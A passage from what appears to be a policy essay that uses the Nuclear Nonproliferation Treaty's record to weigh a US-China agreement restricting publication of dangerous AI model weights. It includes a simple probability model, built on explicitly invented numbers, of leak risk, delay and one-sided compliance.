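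Some NPT members did want a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes governments that sign reluctantly, under pressure from allies, and are then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In other countries, a new government wants a bomb after its predecessor has signed, but fears that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains these countries, but researchers can't easily identify them, because every member has reason to say it never wanted a bomb.

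Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. The estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those yearly rates stayed constant, the probability of starting a programme within a decade would be about 50% outside the treaty and 11% inside it.

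This method can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. But only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change the findings. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study the most credible of its kind, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

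History offers some support for their result. No country has built nuclear weapons while a treaty member under full inspections. Inspectors also revealed much about the secret programmes in North Korea and Iran, which gave other governments grounds for sanctions. Membership may help even where it restrains nobody. Kaplow (2015) argues that treaties that only sort countries by what they want still provide useful information, especially when there are several. For example, a government that refuses both the NPT and stricter inspections gives others a reason to watch it.

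Robichaud gives most of the credit to measures that governments added later. He compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Alliances gave countries less reason to want a bomb, export controls made one harder to build, and sanctions and air strikes made trying riskier. Over time, most governments also came to believe that respectable countries did without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate probably includes some of the effect of this wider system as well as the treaty's. If Washington and Beijing signed a short text on AI and did nothing else, they should expect a smaller effect.

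### Failures and repairs

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty never covered Israel, India or Pakistan, which refused to join. A year after India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Nuclear exporters tightened their rules in response to the test. The treaty's membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built a first bomb.

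Iraq was a worse failure in one respect, because it was a member and inspectors visited it regularly. They checked the sites Iraq had declared, while its scientists worked on a bomb at others. According to CSIS, investigators found a bomb design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium after the 1991 Gulf War. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. Until these discoveries, the IAEA had mainly checked that a country's declarations were correct. Its board then told it to check that they were also complete, and the 1997 Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access. About 140 countries accept the protocol. Syria did not, and the IAEA largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, which Israel bombed in 2007.

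Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network avoided export controls by using front companies and workshops in countries that enforced the controls poorly. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme. The UN Security Council then required all countries to outlaw such trade by private groups.

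Khan's network is the closest nuclear equivalent to a leaked AI model, since one source supplied several customers. But Khan had to supply each customer separately, and each still had to build and run the plants. Libya never got its centrifuges working on a useful scale.

North Korea exploited the exit clause in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Inspectors caught it hiding plutonium in the early 1990s. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments have never closed this loophole, so a member can still legally build enrichment plants and then leave.

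The IAEA now knows less about Iran's nuclear material than it did before Israel and the United States bombed the country's enrichment plants in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attack and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of such material within about a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked this stock for 17 months. In the previous quarter, the only Iranian site it inspected was the undamaged Bushehr power station.

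Inspectors still don't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under continuous aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the IAEA's head sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

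In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over its failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). China and Russia voted against. The next day, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that the committee responsible for UN sanctions could not function. China's vote is a poor sign for an AI agreement, which would rely on Washington and Beijing to punish violators together.

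### The nuclear treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal blocked efforts to extend the treaty. The centre doubts that governments can adapt an approach designed for two superpowers to include a third.

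Arsenals had already begun to grow. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. In March, President Macron announced plans to enlarge the French arsenal.

The members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

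Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, is less alarmed. He notes that a single regional dispute also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and thinks these conferences should not focus on such disputes. The treaty remains in force without a final document, its members still say they support it, and no country has joined the nuclear powers since 2006. The ban on new nuclear states has thus survived the end of limits on American and Russian arsenals. An agreement to stop the spread of AI might likewise last even if efforts to limit the two powers' own models fail.

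### One leak is enough

A nuclear treaty can fail several times and still be worth having, because each failure usually adds one nuclear state. But when a company publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can download them. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose that each of ten sources has a 0.5 probability of letting a dangerous capability spread, and that a treaty cuts this to 0.1. The fivefold cut is close to what Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for the NPT, but nobody knows whether an AI treaty would do as well. If the sources are countries that might build a bomb, the expected number of new nuclear states falls from five to one, which most people would consider a great success.

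If the sources are AI developers, the number of leaks hardly matters, because the first one gives the model to everyone. What matters is the chance of at least one:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − probability for each source)^number of sources

With ten developers, the treaty reduces this chance only from 99.9% to 65%. With three, it reduces it from 88% to 27%.

| Developers | Chance of at least one leak without a treaty | Chance with a treaty |
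|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% |

For ten developers to be as safe as three, the treaty would have to cut the probability for each to about 3%. Keeping the number of developers small is probably easier than making each one that reliable. This is the best argument for chip controls, which help limit the number.

The model assumes that the developers' decisions are independent, but one government can change the rules for all its companies at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the treaty collapses and each developer's chance of a leak returns to 50%. With three developers, the chance of at least one leak would then be 39% instead of 27%. The two governments' commitment to the treaty would therefore matter at least as much as each company's care.

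The model fits published weights best, because stolen weights may stay secret and distilled copies may lack the most dangerous abilities. Publication also cannot be undone, whereas South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

Drawing on the repairs to the nuclear system, Robichaud advises people who work on AI not to despair if the first rules are weak, because rules can become stronger after a warning. For AI, this works best if the first model to leak is only moderately dangerous, so that governments can tighten the rules before a worse one exists. Governments would also have to move much faster than they did on nuclear weapons. The Additional Protocol came 27 years after the NPT took effect, while the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

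### What delay is worth

Even a treaty that eventually fails can be valuable if it delays the first leak. If the model's probabilities are annual and there are three developers, the first leak would come on average after about 1.1 years without a treaty and 3.7 years with one, a delay of about two and a half years. With ten developers, the delay would be only about six months.

A delay of two and a half years would last about as long as the dangerous period Schneider expects while people repair their software. Suppose each year of repairs halves the harm a given hacking model could do. A leak delayed by two and a half years would then do 82% less harm, while one delayed by six months would do only 29% less. If companies and public services made no repairs in the meantime, neither delay would reduce the harm.

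Delay also helped to limit nuclear weapons, partly because it gave governments time to change their minds, as those of Argentina and Brazil did. A treaty can't count on criminals to change theirs. To guard against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, governments would have to use the delay to improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile vaccines and find outbreaks sooner.

Delay also helps with only one level of ability at a time. While defenders prepare for one model, developers will be training a stronger one. The treaty would therefore need to hold back each new generation long enough for defenders to catch up.

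### When a weak agreement does harm

An agreement can make leaks less likely and still do harm overall if each leak becomes more damaging. Leaving aside its other costs, it reduces the expected harm from leaks only if

chance of a leak with it × harm per leak with it < chance without it × harm per leak without it

An agreement can fail this test by creating false confidence. Before 1991, Iraq's clean inspection record made its programme look safer than it was. An AI agreement could similarly lead a government to spend less on securing power stations, or a bank to put off an expensive software update. In the example, the harm from a leak would have to more than triple to cancel the treaty's benefit if there were three developers, but would only have to rise by just over half if there were ten. A treaty with many weak points therefore needs strong defences behind it, though governments may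 be tempted to neglect those defences once they have a treaty.

One-sided compliance would cause a different problem. If six of the ten developers are Chinese and four are American, and only the Americans comply, the chance of a leak is still 99%. American companies lose customers to free Chinese models, and defenders can't download American ones. If there are only three developers and two comply, the chance is 60%, which is better than the 88% if none comply but much worse than the 27% if all do.

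A rule on publishing weights limits this danger, because each side would see most violations and could suspend its own restraint in response. A promise to test closed models honestly is riskier. One government could give its companies easy tests for years, while the other accepted delays to its own releases.

An agreement can also speed the spread of a capability through the help it offers. Robichaud writes that Atoms for Peace accelerated the spread of plants that could make bomb fuel, and he cites *Atomic Assistance* (2012), in which Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear aid increased the danger of proliferation. Fuhrmann thus credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons but blames the aid that went with it for encouraging their spread.

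Suppose Washington and Beijing reward third countries with so many chips that new developers appear. If the new developers all follow the rules, the total number of developers would have to grow from three to about 20 before the treaty lost its benefit in the example. But if they ignore the rules, three new developers are enough to raise the chance of a leak to 91%, slightly more than with no treaty. Offering hosted models instead of chips would avoid most of this danger.

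Large advance sales of chips to China would carry a similar risk. If Beijing then broke the agreement, the United States would have helped train the models it wanted to keep closed.

### The costs of having no agreement

Critics can fairly point to these dangers, but they also need to say what would happen without an agreement. McGuire would put more pressure on China, which might slow its developers but would give them no reason to keep their weights closed. Schneider would rely mainly on defence. Governments need a strong defence in any case, and an agreement would give them more time to build one.

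China may also restrict its own models without a deal, in which case an agreement would add less. If Beijing's export rules alone cut the probability of a leak from each of three developers to 0.2, the chance of at least one leak would fall to 49%. A treaty that cut it further to 27% would still help, but would justify smaller concessions. American negotiators should therefore find out what China plans to do anyway before they offer concessions for it.

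Waiting for a better agreement is also risky. Suppose that a perfect treaty is two years away, and that the probabilities in the three-developer example apply to each year. The chance of a leak before the perfect treaty takes effect is then 98% with no treaty in the meantime, and 47% with the weak treaty in force. Waiting is less risky if each developer is much less likely to leak than the example assumes. But diplomats took years to negotiate even the short NPT, so two years is probably optimistic.

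The restraint that an agreement requires also deprives users of the benefits of open weights. This loss is fairly small if the rule covers only the few models that fail a danger test, but it grows quickly if officials apply the rule to every large model or use it to protect their own companies from competition from free models.

Premise 8 therefore holds for a narrow agreement that covers nearly all the developers capable of training a dangerous model and that either side can suspend quickly if the other cheats. Such an agreement would be worth having even if it lasted only a few years, as long as governments kept paying for defence. A broad agreement that required handing over chips at the start in return for promises nobody could check might well be worse than none.
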